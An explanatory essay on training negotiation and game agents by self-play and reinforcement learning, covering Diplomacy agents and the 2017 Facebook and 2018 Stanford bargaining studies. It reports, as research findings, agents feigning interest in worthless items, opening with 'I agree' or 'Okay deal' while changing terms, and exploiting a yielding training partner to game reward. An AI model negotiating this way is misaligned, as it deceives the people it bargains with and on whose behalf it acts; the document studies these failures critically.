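Self-play without human data has produced some of the strongest players of chess and Go. Its ability to do the same in other games depends on whether the players' interests are entirely opposed. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains the difference through equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

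In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $u(x,y)$ be the first player's expected payoff when the first uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$, and let $(x^*,y^*)$ be an equilibrium. The second player's payoff is $-u$, so the second player's best reply to $x^*$ is also the reply that hurts the first player most. It follows that

$$u(x^*,y)\;\ge\;u(x^*,y^*)=v\qquad\text{for every } y$$

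The strategy $x^*$ therefore earns at least $v$ on average against any opponent, including a person with an unfamiliar style. Every equilibrium of such a game has the same value $v$, so it doesn't matter which one self-play finds.

The guarantee no longer holds when interests partly overlap. Suppose two agents each demand a share of 10 points. Each gets what it demanded if the demands total at most 10, and both get nothing otherwise. If they can demand only 4 or 6, the payoffs are as follows, with the agent's points first.

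| | Partner asks for 4 | Partner asks for 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Agent asks for 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

The combinations 6–4 and 4–6 are both equilibria, and self-play may settle on either. If an agent that learned to ask for 6 meets a stranger who learned the same, both get nothing. The partner does best against a demand for 6 by asking for 4, but this is not the reply that hurts the agent most, so the step that gave the guarantee in the zero-sum game fails.

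Lerer and Peysakhovich call such an equilibrium a convention and compare it to which side of the road people drive on. In one experiment, ten agents crossed a grid to reach their goals. Different training runs settled on different sides of the road, and agents scored well with their training partners but worse with agents from a run that used the other side. When the training objective also included a few observed moves from the group an agent would join, self-play usually reached that group's convention. Imitating the same moves without self-play did not. The method assumes that the group already has a stable convention in which everyone responds well to everyone else, which is a strong assumption for people haggling over a price.

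The problem also occurs in purely cooperative games. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) describes how self-play agents that score well together in the card game Hanabi fail with partners trained separately.

Other differences between training and use can also hurt a negotiator. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on isolated negotiations. The agent's rate of successful matches collapsed when rival agents competed with it for scarce demand. An agent of the same design trained against rivals avoided this collapse, but failed because its inputs in use had different values from those in training.

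### Diplomacy without human data

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at once. A unit can support another player's move, but the support counts only if the two orders match exactly. Players can't win without help from others, as *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) points out, so they have to form alliances.

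In the no-press variant of Diplomacy, players can't send messages and can signal only through their moves. The game resembles bargaining because players have to find terms that others will accept, but it tests strategy without dialogue, so an agent's results provide no evidence about degenerate language.

If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is the square of its centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would score 66%, 23% and 11%. The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum across all seven players, but two of them can still both gain while a third loses. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

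In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human games. At each position, DORA considers a limited set of moves for every player and calculates an approximate equilibrium among them. Its networks then learn to predict the equilibrium moves and their value.

DORA was first tested on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, which is zero-sum. It played 26 games against five leading human players, including the top-ranked one, and averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. The theoretical guarantee applies only to an exact equilibrium, but DORA's was approximate. An agent trained specifically to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games.

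Each test in the seven-player game placed one agent among six copies of another. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), learned to imitate human players from more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot also uses networks trained on human games, and it looks one move ahead. The human-started agent in the table learned by nearly the same reinforcement learning method as DORA, but began with networks trained on human games.

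| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DipNet | DORA | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

DORA scored below an equal share against six SearchBots, but a single SearchBot did far worse against six DORAs. DORA scored above an equal share against DipNet, but so did a plain imitation agent with a similar network design, which scored 23.4%. DORA's poor results with unfamiliar agents were probably not just due to weak play, because the second run showed that two agents trained by the same method from different random starts also did badly in games with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate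 runs probably reach different equilibria, none of which has to match how people play.

Starting from weights trained on human games helped considerably, but further self-play made the agent less suited to human-like opponents. Its score against SearchBot fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. Throughout training, this agent picked its candidate moves from a frozen network trained on human games. When Bakhtin and colleagues let that network change as well, the score was only 20.5% after 100,000 updates.

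### Diplomacy with a human anchor

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play close to human behaviour throughout training. When their agent, Diplodocus, plans a move, it models each player as seeking a high score but incurring a KL penalty for departing from a model of human play. The size of the penalty varies, to allow for some players who behave almost exactly like the human model and others who care mostly about winning. Diplodocus applies only a very small penalty to its own moves after the opening turn, so the human model mainly affects its predictions of other players and leaves it fairly free in how it responds to them.

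Bakhtin and colleagues tested the agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. All players were anonymous, and the people knew that one player was an agent but not which one. To discourage collusion, the people received an hourly wage instead of a prize for winning. The games were meant to end at a random point that nobody knew in advance, but a contractor stopped roughly the first 80 too early.

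The table ranks players by Elo rating, which adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the country each player was given. It covers the 43 participants, human and AI, who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score (± one standard error) | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4% | 50 |
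| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3% | 50 |

The two versions of Diplodocus were trained with different penalties. DORA scored close to an equal share, so it played roughly like an average participant, even though it had beaten top players in the two-player game. The 14-point gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is nearly three times its standard error. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps between Diplodocus and the best humans are too small to show which is stronger.

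BRBot's training is the closest counterpart to the standard method for negotiation agents. It learned to maximise its own score while the other six players followed the human imitation model. It did well against people, and the tournament results don't clearly show whether it or Diplodocus was stronger. The difference was larger in a population of other agents, where BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28–29%. However, five of the eight agents in that population used the same planning algorithm as Diplodocus, which may have favoured it. Bakhtin and colleagues argue that an agent trained against an imitation model learns to exploit blunders that real people seldom make. Negotiation agents trained against a partner that concedes too easily make the same kind of error.

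Three expert players also reviewed games from each agent without knowing which agent was which. One said DORA failed to account for human vindictiveness, and another said it attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, though they disagreed about which, and one rated Diplodocus-Low "very weak". An expert who otherwise praised Diplodocus-High noticed that it often kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined. A human anchor may therefore not remove all of the stubbornness, even in an agent that plays well with people.

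DipNet learned from far more games than Deal or No Deal has dialogues, but an anchor to human behavior may need much less data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines about 60 years of simulated driving with 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Drivers trained by self-play alone could be aggressive and squeeze through narrow gaps. Those trained with the recordings as well waited for others to pass and coordinated better with models of human drivers. The comparison doesn't show how they would do among real human drivers.

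## Facebook's item-division negotiators, 2017

Lewis and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent beat its fixed partner, the imitation model, by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people, it lost 4.3 to 5.0 and scored lower than the imitation model had, even though supervised updates on the human dialogues had continued throughout its training.

### Planning with rollouts

Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of making the imitation model pursue points. Reinforcement learning changes the network's weights. Dialogue rollouts leave the weights alone and change how the agent picks its next message. On each turn, an agent that uses rollouts goes through these steps:

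1. It samples 10 candidate messages from its own network.
2. For each candidate, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both players' messages.
3. It works out which division each simulated conversation leads to and what that division is worth to it.
4. It sends the candidate with the highest average value.

The network can write the other player's messages because supervised training taught it to predict the words of both sides. It doesn't know the other player's values, so it has to guess the replies from the conversation so far. The value of a candidate message $u$ is

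$$R(u) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} r_A(o_s)\,p_\theta(o_s \mid x^{(s)}, g)$$

where $x^{(s)}$ is the $s$-th simulated conversation, $o_s$ is the likeliest division at its end, $r_A(o_s)$ is what the agent would score, and $g$ is its list of items and values. The probability $p_\theta$ lowers the value of conversations that end ambiguously, since both players score zero if they enter different divisions.

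Lewis gives an example in which the agent simulates each of two possible replies twice. The partner has offered the agent one book and claimed the rest. If the agent accepts, both simulations end with 2 points. If it refuses and demands all three hats, the simulated partner gives in once, which earns the agent 9 points, and offers a compromise once, which earns it 6. Refusing averages 7.5 points, so the agent refuses.

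The simulated partner in a rollout gives in as readily as the fixed partner in training, so refusing an offer looks safer in the simulation than it is with a person.

### Four agents, two kinds of partner

Lewis and colleagues tested the imitation model, each method alone, and both methods together on scenarios not used in training. The table lists the agent's score first and its partner's second. A failed negotiation counts as zero for both.

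| Agent | Score against imitation model | Agreement rate | Score against people | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.4–5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7–5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 7.1–4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3–5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3–5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2–5.4 | 72.1% |
| RL with rollouts | 8.3–4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6–4.2 | 57.2% |

The agent that combined RL with rollouts reached the most agreements in simulation but the fewest with people, and its agreement rate fell by 37 percentage points. The rate fell by 23 points for the agent that used RL alone and by 11 for the imitation model. Because the imitation model was trained without reward, part of the drop must have another cause.

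The deals that did go through look much better for the reward-seeking agents.

| Agent | Score in agreed deals, imitation model | Pareto-optimal | Score in agreed deals, people | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 6.2–6.2 | 49.6% | 6.2–7.6 | 66.2% |
| RL | 7.9–4.7 | 58.6% | 6.4–7.5 | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 7.9–5.5 | 63.7% | 7.1–7.4 | 78.3% |
| RL with rollouts | 8.8–4.5 | 74.8% | 8.0–7.1 | 82.4% |

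Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL) outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with people holds on some measures but not others. The RL agent scored slightly higher than the imitation model in agreed deals (6.4 against 6.2) and trailed its human partners by less (0.7 points against 1.1), but its average over all negotiations was lower (4.3 against 4.7). Rollouts without RL produced the best average, 5.2. The paper gives no error margins, so gaps of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

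Facebook announced that its best agent, which combined reinforcement learning with rollouts, had matched human negotiators. The agent outscored the people it negotiated with, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2. Both sides did worse than people in the recorded dialogues, who averaged 6.0 points with one another. Together, the agent and its human partner scored 8.8 points per negotiation, compared with 10.5 for the imitation model and its human partner.

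Lewis and colleagues had told the participants that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to realize they weren't. The negotiations therefore probably failed because of how the agents bargained, rather than because people knew they were facing a machine. Low stakes may also have made it easy to leave. Crowdworkers in the original data collection earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score, so if the tests paid the same, a person who refused a bad deal lost very little.

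### Insistence, false agreement and feigned interest

In negotiations with people, RL with rollouts took 7.2 turns per dialogue, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues found that the reward-seeking agents often just rephrased the same demand each turn, a tactic that worked better on the imitation model than on people.

In one dialogue from Lewis's talk, the agent says "I will take the balls and hat" four times. Meanwhile, its partner offers the hat and the book, asks for two balls and the book, asks whether the agent is reading the messages, and gives up with "No deal".

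Insisting could also turn out well. In another dialogue, the pool held a book, a hat and three balls. The agent offered the balls, which were worthless to it, in exchange for the book and the hat. The person asked for the book and offered everything else, but the agent replied "Ok" and then repeated its demand in different words. The person accepted, and the agent won by 10 points to 6. Each item went to the player who valued it more, so no other division would have given the pair a higher joint score. The agent couldn't have known this, because it never saw the person's values.

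The "Ok" in that exchange resembles a habit that people found frustrating. The RL agent with rollouts often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because messages that begin this way usually come at the end of the human dialogues, and the other player rarely continues to bargain. An agent trained on those dialogues would therefore predict that a counter-offer is more likely to succeed if it starts with "I agree".

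Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, looked for a closely related trick, appearing to confirm a deal while changing its terms. For example, one player offers two hats and the other replies, "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". They found it only in agents that used rollouts. This suggests that the trick comes from planning against a gullible simulated partner, which doesn't require reinforcement learning.

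The most publicised behaviour was feigned interest. In the paper's example, an agent and a person divide four books, two hats and a ball, and the agent values only the hats, at 5 points each. It starts by asking for everything except the ball. When the person refuses, the agent says it needs the hats and the person can have the rest, which looks like a concession even though the books are worth no points to it. The person accepts, and the agent scores 10 to the person's 6.

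Lewis and colleagues say that their agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. They explain that a deceptive message is unlikely under the imitation model, because people were generally honest in the recordings, but can still earn a high reward. They report numerous cases but don't give a count. An agent that opens by asking for nearly everything will also often ask for items it doesn't value, without any plan to trade them away later. The paper doesn't include a comparison with how often the imitation model asked for worthless items, which would have helped to distinguish deception from simply asking for nearly everything.

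### The imitation model's opposite fault

The imitation model was too willing to compromise. In the deals it reached with people, it averaged 6.2 points and they averaged 7.6. When two copies of the model negotiated with each other, they split the points evenly, but only about half of their deals were Pareto-optimal, compared with 76.9% in the human dialogues. In the other deals, at least one side could have gained points without the other losing any.

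Besides the high agreement rate in the recordings, Lewis and colleagues mention another reason why the model readily accepts offers. There are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one, so a model that predicts likely words puts a lot of probability on a few short acceptances and spreads the rest over many possible counter-offers.

The sampling method may have made this worse. Lewis and colleagues doubled the network's raw scores for each word before sampling, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that people accept a certain offer 40% of the time, always starting with "deal", and otherwise start a counter-offer with one of six other words, at 10% each. Squaring and rescaling raises the probability of "deal" from 40% to 73%. The effect would reverse if most counter-offers started with the same word. Lewis and colleagues did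 not measure how much the sampling contributed.

The imitation model also relied on stock sentences before any reinforcement learning. When it negotiated with itself, 76% of its messages were copies of messages in the training data. Most of the new ones were fluent English. Yarats and Lewis got a similar result with a later imitation model, which sent 751 different messages in 1,000 dialogues and had copied 82% of those messages from its training data. It sent generic replies such as "deal" and "ok" 815 times.

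### How much the language changed

Reinforcement learning raised the network's perplexity on held-out human dialogues from 5.47 to 5.86, so the typical probability it assigned to a person's next word fell from about 18% to 17%.

A second measure supports Lewis and colleagues' caution that higher perplexity need not mean worse language. They had each agent rank 2,083 different human messages and recorded the rank of the message a person had actually sent. Its average rank was 522 for the imitation model and 518 for the RL agent, so the RL agent was no less human-like by this measure. The average rank was 844 for the agent that used only rollouts. That agent used the imitation model's weights unchanged, so the difference must come from its choice of messages.

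Other researchers found more damage with the same schedule of one supervised update for every four reinforcement learning updates. In the reproduction described in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, the agent's score against the simulated partner rose from 3.75 to 7.61 and its agreement rate from 59% to 86%. But its perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, and the number of different messages it sent across 200 test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The two experiments used different networks, and the reproduction selected its final agent by performance against simulated partners, which may have favoured a version that had drifted further. Lewis's slides describe reinforcement learning as "sensitive to hyperparameters", the settings a researcher chooses before training.

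Interleaving at this rate therefore doesn't reliably prevent degenerate language. Separating the choice of what to say from the wording worked better. Yarats and Lewis trained a network to sort messages into 50 codes for each pool of items, by their effect on the rest of the dialogue. "I want the hat" and "I need the hat, you can have all the books and the balls" can share a code because they propose the same deal. A second network turns a code into a sentence. Reinforcement learning changes only the part that chooses the code, so it can't damage the grammar.

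Their agent repeated a message word for word in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained like the one from 2017. This count misses rephrased demands, which were the more common complaint about the original agents. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* reports a similar benefit from learned codes, without interleaving. The number of different messages rose from 58 to 202 during reinforcement learning, and the final score was nearly as high, at 7.27. But the agent earned that score against the same yielding partner, so it doesn't show that the agent would bargain acceptably with people.

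Yarats and Lewis tested their agents with people. The test had 1,415 dialogues, some of them between two people, and participants rated their partner's language from 1 to 5.

| Negotiator | Score | Language rating | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-by-word imitation | 5.30 | 3.56 | 3.96 |
| Word-by-word, RL | 6.01 | 3.52 | 3.99 |
| Word-by-word, rollouts | 6.99 | 3.43 | 4.38 |
| Imitation with codes | 5.42 | 3.68 | 3.07 |
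| Codes, RL | 6.26 | 3.60 | 6.52 |
| Codes, rollouts | 7.45 | 3.55 | 4.89 |
| Person | 6.64 | 3.85 | 6.36 |

Reinforcement learning hardly changed the ratings, so people did not find the RL agents' English much worse. Reinforcement learning also raised the score, contrary to the 2017 result. Yarats and Lewis do not report agreement rates or the partners' scores, so it's unclear whether their agents were refused less often or just got better deals.

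### Why the partner stayed fixed

When both negotiators were learning, their messages drifted far from English. In an example from Lewis's talk, one agent writes "balls have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" many times, and the other answers "i i can i i i everything else" followed by a row of full stops.

When both networks are trained together, each can adapt to whatever the other writes. A fixed imitation model has learned to respond only to messages like those in the recordings, so training against it encourages the learning agent to stay closer to English.

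That reason is fairly weak. Yarats and Lewis note that an agent can still earn a high reward by finding meaningless strings that its fixed partner never saw in training but happens to answer favourably. Lewis and colleagues used both the fixed partner and interleaving, and did not report the separate effect of each.

Updating both sides remains difficult with modern language models. Wang and colleagues trained one model to phone potential car buyers and ask to add them on WeChat, a messaging app, and a second to play the customer. Both started from supervised training and had a small KL penalty. When they learned at the same time without further safeguards, the sales agent's reward fell after about 25 rounds and its messages became repetitive templates. Training remained stable when each model sometimes faced earlier versions of the other and the customer changed more slowly than the sales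 agent. Wang and colleagues removed both safeguards at once, so it's unclear which mattered more.

When the two models were trained with a shared reward, they learned behaviors that increased it without making the agent better at selling. In tests with a separate simulated customer, the agent succeeded at least once in three calls for 38.0% of customer profiles, compared with 89.6% when each model had its own reward.

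### The "secret language" story

Facebook published its account of the negotiators on 14 June 2017, and newspapers soon misrepresented the agents' drift from English. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Many reports suggested that the researchers had shut the agents down out of fear.

Lewis corrected this in a statement to Snopes, a fact-checking website: "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they stopped the experiments in which the agents weren't using English normally, changed the training and carried on. Lewis compared stopping those experiments to stopping any other job on a computer, and said the drift was neither important nor particularly surprising.

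The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) also rejected the shutdown story, but said the researchers had fixed a "software bug". Lewis's explanation is more precise. The program did what the researchers had told it to do, but their reward counted only success in the negotiation, not good English.

It is less certain whether the garbled messages amounted to a language. Kahn translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest (*In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, 2026). Dhruv Batra, one of the 2017 researchers, had suggested at the time that agents might repeat a word five times to ask for five copies of an item. Lewis said the agents had a simple language "in some sense". But the 2017 paper includes no test of whether a listener could work out from such strings what an agent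 wanted. When Cao and colleagues ran such a test on selfish agents that had invented their own messages, the messages revealed almost nothing about what the agents valued.

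## Stanford's price and item bargainers, 2018

In Lewis and colleagues' agents, one network chose both the demand and its wording, so reward training could damage either. He He and colleagues at Stanford University split these jobs between two parts of the agent and applied reward training only to the part that chooses the move. The agents' messages stayed grammatical. But agents trained to maximize their own score still did not compromise, and most of their price negotiations with people ended without a deal.

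### Haggling over second-hand goods

Messages in Deal or No Deal are mostly direct offers such as "I want the ball". To get richer bargaining, He and colleagues took 1,402 adverts for housing, furniture, cars, bikes, phones and electronics from Craigslist, a classified-advertising website. Crowdworkers played buyer and seller. Both saw the advert and its listing price, but only the buyer saw a target price, set at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listing price. Either player could make a formal offer at any time, which the other could accept or reject. Either could also quit.

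The 6,682 recorded dialogues average 9.2 turns, with 15.5 tokens per turn. Turns are about twice as long as in Deal or No Deal, and the vocabulary is five times as large. Players praised the goods, appealed to sympathy and bargained over extras such as free delivery.

The score, called utility, depends only on the price. With listing price $L$, buyer's target $t$ and midpoint $m = (L+t)/2$, a deal at price $p$ is worth

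$$u_{\text{buyer}}(p) = \frac{m-p}{m-t}, \qquad u_{\text{seller}}(p) = -\,u_{\text{buyer}}(p)$$

The buyer scores 1 at the buyer's target price, the seller scores 1 at the listing price, and both score 0 at the midpoint. In one recorded dialogue, a television was listed at $275 and the buyer's target was $192. They settled on $225, which scores about 0.2 for the buyer and −0.2 for the seller. The seller also agreed to deliver the television, which does not affect the score.

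Any gain one side makes on the price is a loss for the other. Both sides still have an interest in reaching a deal, because an agent in training gets a reward of −1 for a failed negotiation, the same as for a deal at the other side's ideal price.

### One message through the three parts

In the television dialogue, the buyer complains that $275 is high for a ten-year-old set and ends with "How about 150?" A seller agent built from He and colleagues' three parts would handle the message like this:

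1. The parser turns the message into a dialogue act. It finds prices and keywords, checks them against an ordered list of hand-written rules, and takes the first match. The first price in a negotiation counts as a proposal, so the result is propose(price=150). The complaint about the television's age is not part of the code.
2. The manager, a neural network, reads the sequence of acts so far and chooses the next one. It works with rescaled prices, on which the seller's target of $275 is 1 and an assumed bottom line of 70% of the listing price, $192.50, is 0. The buyer's $150 becomes about −0.52. The human seller countered at $245, or 0.64, so imitation training makes a counter-offer near 0.64 more likely here.
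3. The generator finds recorded messages in which someone made a counter-offer in reply to a proposal. It ranks them by how closely the preceding message resembles the buyer's, then samples one of the best matches. If that message is "How about [price]?", the agent fills in the number and sends "How about $245?"

Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which picks dialogue acts and doesn't generate words. The manager also has far fewer choices to learn. In a dialogue of average length, it picks four or five acts, while a word-by-word agent produces about 70 tokens.

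The parser has a separate code, insist, for repeating the previous offer. The manager can therefore learn to badger by favouring a single act.

### Nine agents and a human comparison

He He and colleagues trained one imitation model on words and another on dialogue acts. They then used reinforcement learning to make three agents from each model, one for each of three rewards. The utility agents were rewarded for their own score, the fairness agents for keeping the two sides' scores close, and the length agents for keeping the conversation going. A ninth agent combined dialogue acts with hand-written rules.

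On the price task, each learning agent trained for 5,000 dialogues against a fixed imitation model. He and colleagues kept the version with the highest validation reward and used neither interleaving nor rollouts.

Crowdworkers then negotiated with a randomly assigned agent or with another worker. Afterwards they rated their partner from 1 to 5 on whether they had shown "reasonable human behavior". The table gives the results on the price task.

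| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Utility | Agreement rate | Messages per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% | 10.2 |
| Word imitation model | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% | 7.8 |
| Act imitation model | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% | 14.0 |
| Acts with hand-written rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Words, utility | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% | 2.5 |
| Acts, utility | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% | 6.7 |
| Words, fairness | 1.8 | −0.62 | 75% | 9.4 |
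| Acts, fairness | 3.0 | −0.28 | 68% | 7.1 |
| Words, length | 1.9 | −0.79 | 85% | 13.8 |
| Acts, length | 3.0 | 0.89 | 40% | 11.8 |

The utility column must leave out failed negotiations, since an agent that reaches a deal 31% of the time could not otherwise average 1.00.

The two imitation models got similar ratings, with no statistically significant difference. He et al. say in the text that the word model bargained more like a person, but a caption says the act model did. Their figures favour the act model on utility and agreement rate, although the word model's dialogues were closer to human length.

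In two chats about the same $60 fitness tracker, the word model bargained less firmly than the act model. As the buyer, the word model offered $52, then agreed to pay the full $60 when the seller repeated the price. The act model opened at $36 and paid $49.

### A repertoire of three sentences

Reinforcement learning on words led the agents to repeat a few sentences. On the price task, each agent's three most common sentences made up 81.6% of messages for the utility agent and 100% for the fairness and length agents. None of the three rewards encourages variety, so this repetition fits the earlier explanation of how policy-gradient updates narrow an agent's language.

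The utility agent almost always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. Its dialogues averaged only 2.5 messages, so it was making a take-it-or-leave-it offer more than badgering its partner. The length agent did repeat itself within a conversation. In one chat it twice told the seller "it's in good condition condition", even though it was supposed to be the buyer.

The ratings fell from 3.0 for the word imitation model to between 1.7 and 1.9 for the three agents. These ratings can miss that an agent repeats the same sentences across chats, though, because each worker judged only one chat, and a repeated sentence looks ordinary to someone who reads it once.

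Something like this may have happened on Deal or No Deal, where the word agent trained on fairness scored 3.2. Most of its offers were reasonable and people accepted them immediately, so its conversations were short and sounded natural. The word agents trained on the other two rewards tended to pick an offer and repeat one sentence, such as "i need the ball", and scored 1.7 and 1.6.

### What dialogue acts did not repair

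The act agents were easier to talk to. Under all three rewards, they scored at least 1.1 points higher for human-likeness on the price task than the matching word agents. Their behavior also varied with the reward. As a buyer, for instance, the length agent phrased 42.4% of its messages as questions, compared with 30.2% for the other models.

But the utility agent reached a deal in only 22% of its price negotiations, a lower rate than the word agent with its three sentences. It had learned to make an offer and refuse to change it. That often worked on its training partner but frustrated many people.

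An agent can be just as stubborn when its wording is fluent. In another chat about the fitness tracker, the act agent trained on length asked the seller to consider $36, then asked "how about 36?", then apologised and asked whether the seller would accept $36. After the seller refused to go below $50, the agent entered a formal offer of $36. Counting repeated sentences would mostly miss this problem because the agent worded each request differently.

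Both utility agents look successful in the table because their utility of 1.00 covers only the few negotiations in which they reached a deal. Multiplying that utility by the agreement rate and subtracting a penalty for failures gives their average result over all negotiations.

| Negotiator | Failure counts as −1 | Failure counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Word imitation model | −0.49 | −0.24 |
| Words, utility | −0.38 | 0.31 |
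| Act imitation model | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Acts, utility | −0.56 | 0.22 |
| Acts with hand-written rules | −0.08 | 0.17 |

With the −1 penalty for failure used in training, the act agent trained on utility did much worse with people than the imitation model it started from. Without the penalty, the order reverses and both utility agents score higher than the other three in this table. A buyer might reasonably want such an agent when choosing among a dozen similar adverts, but not when they need a particular car. The training failed by the standard that He and colleagues set, because they heavily penalised failure to reach a deal.

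The Stanford paper concludes that the act agents optimised their rewards while staying reasonably human-like. The results with people only partly support this. On the price task, the act agent rewarded for longer conversations had shorter ones than its imitation model, averaging 11.8 messages against 14.0. The agent trained on fairness gave away more on average, with a utility of −0.28 against the imitation model's 0.06.

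The fairness result is hard to interpret because the reported gap between the two sides is exactly twice the average utility in every row. Large wins and large losses would cancel out in this measure, so it doesn't show how evenly the individual deals were split.

### Splitting the difference

The agent with hand-written rules had the highest human-likeness of any agent on both tasks. On the price task, a simple statistical model trained on the human dialogues chooses the type of act, and a rule sets the price. When the agent counters, it proposes the average of the two sides' latest prices, so a buyer at $36 facing a seller at $50 would offer $43. The agent rejects any formal offer worse than its bottom line and accepts all others.

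On Deal or No Deal, the agent estimates how much each item is worth to its partner. When the two disagree, it gives up the item whose value to itself minus its estimated value to the partner is lowest, and claims an item with an estimated value of zero to the partner. It accepts any proposal that is better than the previous one or meets a preset target.

The price rule worked better with people than reward training did, with a 75% agreement rate and an average utility of 0.23 in its deals. It would be easy to exploit, but the people in the test had no reason to know this. If the seller never moved from $50, the agent's next offers would be $46.50 and $48.25, so the seller could get nearly the full price by waiting. As a buyer, the agent also treats the listing price as the most it will pay, so it would accept a formal offer at that price.

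### The same agents on Deal or No Deal

He and colleagues also tested the agents on the item-division game. Here the scores appear to count failures as zero.

| Negotiator | Human-likeness | Agent's score–partner's score | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.6 | 5.5–5.3 | 78% |
| Word imitation model | 3.8 | 4.7–5.0 | 70% |
| Act imitation model | 3.2 | 5.2–5.0 | 67% |
| Acts with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2–5.2 | 72% |
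| Words, utility | 1.7 | 2.9–1.8 | 33% |
| Acts, utility | 2.8 | 3.3–2.3 | 38% |
| Words, fairness | 3.2 | 5.7–5.9 | 79% |
| Acts, fairness | 3.5 | 4.2–5.4 | 77% |

The word agent trained on fairness earned 5.7 points per negotiation, almost twice as many as the word agent trained to earn points. The latter outscored its partner by roughly 8.8 points to 5.5 in the deals it made, but it made too few of them. The fairness reward did not always help, since the act agent trained on it earned a point less than its imitation model and had the largest gap between the two sides' scores of any agent.

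The word agent trained on utility is similar to Lewis and colleagues' RL agent, which reached agreement with people 67.3% of the time. He He and colleagues used the Facebook group's code without interleaving, and their agent reached agreement only 33% of the time. The studies also differed in other ways, so the lack of interleaving may not explain the lower rate.

| | Lewis and colleagues | He and colleagues |
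|---|---|---|
| Supervised updates during reinforcement learning | One after every four | None |
| Stated reward for a failed negotiation | 0 | −1 |
| What participants knew | Told that their partner was a person | Asked afterwards whether their partner had behaved like one |
| Agreement rate, two people | 80.1% | 78% |
| Agreement rate, word imitation model | 76.5% | 70% |
| Agreement rate, word agent trained on score | 67.3% | 33% |

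The human and imitation baselines are fairly close, so differences between the participants probably don't explain the whole gap. Reward training lowered the agreement rate by 37 percentage points in one study and by 9 in the other. The harsher penalty for failure should have made He and colleagues' agent more willing to settle, so it is an unlikely cause. But the comparison is suggestive at most, because the two groups ran their tests separately and neither trained the same agent with and without interleaving.

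### Learned codes instead of hand-written acts

Someone has to write the parser's rules for each new task. Yarats and Lewis avoided this by having a network learn its own codes for messages, as described in the previous section. Their imitation model with codes relied less on stock sentences than a comparable model without them. In 1,000 dialogues, 60% of its distinct messages were new, compared with 18% for the other model. However, it contradicted itself in 23 messages, for example by claiming and giving away the same item, compared with 11 for the other model.

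Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi had the same aim in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*. Their agent describes each message with ten variables that can each take 20 values, which allows about 10 trillion combinations. As with Yarats and Lewis's codes, reinforcement learning changes only the agent's choice of values. After training, the agent asked about its partner's preferences, tried different offers and insisted on key items.

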